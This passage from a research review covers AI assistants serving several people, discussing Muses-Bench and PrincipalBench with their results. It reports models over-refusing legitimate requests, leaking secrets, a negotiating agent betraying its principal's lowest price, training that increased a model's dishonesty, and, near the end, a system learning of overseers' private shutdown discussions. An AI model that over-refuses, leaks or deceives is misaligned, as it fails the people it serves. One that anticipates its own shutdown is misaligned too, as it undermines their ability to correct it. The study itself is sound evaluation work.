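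Fickinger and colleagues computed how a simulated person would try to manipulate a robot that pooled two people's routes across a small grid. Her best strategy was to take the route she liked most when the other person's interests overlapped with hers, but she did better with a misleading route when the other person cared only about something worthless to her.

Serving several people is harder for a robot than serving one, even if they are all honest. A robot serving one person can do what she suggests most often, as long as she is more likely to suggest the best option than any other option. In a group, the suggestions mostly show each person's favourite, and the best option for the group may be nobody's favourite.

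In a follow-up also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) call a game "collegial" if people earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions. They proved that people's work in such a game reveals their preferences straightforwardly. This is encouraging when an assistant joins a team whose members still do most of the work. However, people delegate in order to do less themselves, so their incentive to be honest weakens as they come to rely on the assistant.

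### Serving people with different authority

So far, everyone has had an equal right to instruct the assistant and to see what it knows. In an office, people's rights differ. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the assistant's task as choosing an action *a* to

maximise Σ wᵢUᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), subject to a ∈ F(C_share, Π)

For each person *i*, wᵢ is a weight, Uᵢ measures how well the action serves them, Cᵢ is their private information and pᵢ is their authority. F is the set of actions that a stated policy Π permits, given the shared information C_share. The policy can forbid the assistant from satisfying a junior person's request when it conflicts with a senior person's, or from revealing information to anyone who lacks permission to see it. Without these constraints, the weighted sum would let the assistant reveal someone's salary if enough colleagues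 wanted to know it.

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called Muses-Bench around three office scenarios and tested 26 language models on it. In the first, several people give instructions at once. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model, while an engineer asks the assistant to continue it and post updates on his blog. The assistant has to choose which requests to accept, then carry them out. Its score for choosing is

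F₁ = 2 × (valid requests accepted) / (requests accepted + valid requests)

If four requests are valid and the assistant accepts three of them plus one it should have refused, it scores 6/8, or 75%. A separate score measures whether it met checkable conditions, such as a word limit, when carrying out the requests.

In the second scenario, the assistant guards confidential information, such as a salary database. It should answer the human resources director and refuse an engineer, who may falsely claim authorisation, apply pressure or play a role. One score measures whether the assistant protects the information, and another measures how well it serves people allowed to see it. In the third scenario, the assistant has to find a meeting time that suits all required attendees, some of whom don't say when they are free until it asks.

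The table gives results for ten of the models, as percentages.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Serving authorised users | Arranging meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
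| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.1 | 86.6 | 94.9 | 78.2 | 67.1 | 82.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.1 | 54.6 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 58.9 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.2 | 34.5 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 22.9 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

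The best models were good at working out whose instructions to follow, but they were worse at carrying those instructions out when people's requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 94.2% with compatible requests to 86.8% with conflicting ones, and GLM-5.3's fell from 94.2% to 91.2%.

Many models protected information by refusing too much. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed anything it shouldn't, but it scored only 60.4% for serving people entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem. Protection also tended to weaken as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% by the tenth, so a single-question test would have missed most of its leaks.

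Scheduling meetings was the hardest task for most models. In a further experiment with four of the models, Yang and colleagues kept the same people and calendars but had a single organiser answer for everyone, which raised success rates by 15 to 32 percentage points. With all availability disclosed from the start, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63% to 94%. These results suggest that the models could find a free hour but had trouble keeping track of several people's separate answers.

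The usual chat format may contribute to this because it has only one role for "the user". Yang and colleagues had to put everyone's requests under that role and label each with its author. But the presence of other people sometimes helped. GPT-5.2 leaked confidential information in 32% of conversations when it was alone with someone trying to extract it, but in none when legitimate users were also taking part.

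Some models may also defer to people with senior job titles even when told that someone else is in charge. In another test, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and told the models that authority followed responsibility for the task. Three of the four models handled this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by nearly seven points. If an intern were put in charge of the Lisbon trip, the assistant might still defer to her manager.

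These are useful tests of whether a model can follow a policy, but they don't show whether it can find a fair one. Yang and colleagues fixed the weights in advance, so no model had to learn how much anyone cared or decide how much anyone should count. Authority determines everything in the first scenario, a list of permissions determines who sees what in the second, and everyone counts equally in the third. All the users are invented, and a language model plays them in the second and third scenarios. When the researchers used a weaker model to play them, success in arranging meetings fell by 3 to 28 points. Human raters found a sample of 60 cases mostly plausible, which supports the choice of scenarios more than the exact scores.

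### Representing one person to another

An assistant that phones a hotel to negotiate a refund has one principal, but it spends most of its time talking to someone else. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 language models in this position. In one example, a woman selling her car asks for $15,000 and privately tells her assistant that she would accept $12,000. When a buyer asks for her lowest price, the assistant tells him. He then offers $11,500, and the assistant agrees and adds that she seems keen to sell.

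Li and Shi's benchmark, PrincipalBench, covers several ways a model can fail its principal, such as revealing her secrets, giving in to pressure or hinting that she is desperate. It also includes ordinary requests from the principal herself, so that a model can't do well by refusing everything.

Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of trials. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, GPT-5-mini in 54%, GPT-5 in 71% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75%. The three worst models leaked information in only 3% of conversations, but refused or neglected legitimate requests in 67%. The nine better models leaked information in 12% and refused or neglected legitimate requests in 14%.

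Telling models to be loyal helped only some of them. Li and Shi wrote seven rules, including one to treat the other party as a stranger whose claims prove nothing. In single runs, the rules cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12% but raised GPT-5-mini's from 44% to 76%. The rules also led models to mistake the principal for the stranger. This happened in nine of 12 separate cases designed to provoke the mistake. Labeling each message to show whom the assistant was addressing reduced that to three, so the lack of such labels in ordinary chat formats probably contributes to the problem.

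Li and Shi also trained small models to imitate a larger one that had been given the rules. One such model at first leaked less and refused less than before, but over repeated runs neither improvement could be distinguished from chance. No later round of training improved on the first in both respects, and reinforcement learning from that point increased refusals without reducing leaks. Li and Shi conclude that the trade-off between leaking and refusing is structural, which seems premature because most of the training experiments used models with only 8 billion parameters. GLM-5.3 scored above 90% in Muses-Bench both for protecting information and for serving authorised users, although that was a different test. The opponents in PrincipalBench were language models, and a skilled human negotiator might extract more. Li works for Pine AI, whose agents negotiate bills for customers, and so has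 a commercial interest in the subject.

The benchmark has no category for lying to the other party, though one of its seven rules forbids inventing facts. This gap is important because a system can serve its principal by deceiving everyone else. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's account of training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents. Anthropic found that the training had contributed to dishonesty and dropped it for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam.

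### Which problems from 2020 researchers have taken up

Critch and Krueger's 2020 agenda sets out five research directions, numbered 21 to 25, on how several people can delegate to one system. Direction 24, which has received the most attention of the five, concerns finding a plan that people can accept when they still disagree. Critch and Krueger wanted systems to weigh conflicting preferences, allow for conflicting beliefs, and ensure that nobody regrets sharing honest information. Research on voting rules and reward models has since made much progress on preferences, and Kleine Buening and colleagues have made some on honesty. Beliefs have been neglected by comparison, and none of the training methods described here allows for people who disagree about facts, such as two people who want the same holiday but disagree about whether it will rain.

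Direction 23 is to help people settle disagreements about facts, and Direction 22 is to model how a committee deliberates. The Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for a group and revises them after criticism, partly addresses both. It predicts how members will rank a statement, but it doesn't check facts or predict how members might change one another's minds. A system that could predict those changes would save a committee time by filling in details missing from the committee's instructions. Critch and Krueger warn that such a system could also help someone manipulate the committee.

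Critch and Krueger's Direction 21 is about letting the people who oversee a system discuss it in private. A committee member who suspects that a system is dangerous may hesitate to propose shutting it down if the system could find out and prepare. Besides ordinary security, Critch and Krueger suggest designing systems to act as though they had never seen such discussions, though people might then fail to notice a leak. Muses-Bench and PrincipalBench test whether an assistant keeps one person's information from another, but not whether people can keep information from the assistant, which is harder now that assistants can read their email and calendars.

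Direction 25 is to share control over whether a system runs. The simplest method is to require a password from each person before it starts, and cryptographers have developed more sophisticated ones. None of the studies described here tests such a method on a shared assistant, and choosing who may stop the system is difficult even in the cake example. If Bob can shut down the robot alone, he can do so as soon as he sees a red cake, which gives Alice little reason to accept the bet. If shutting it down takes both of them, Bob can't stop a faulty robot without Alice's consent, which she may refuse if she is about to receive a whole cake.
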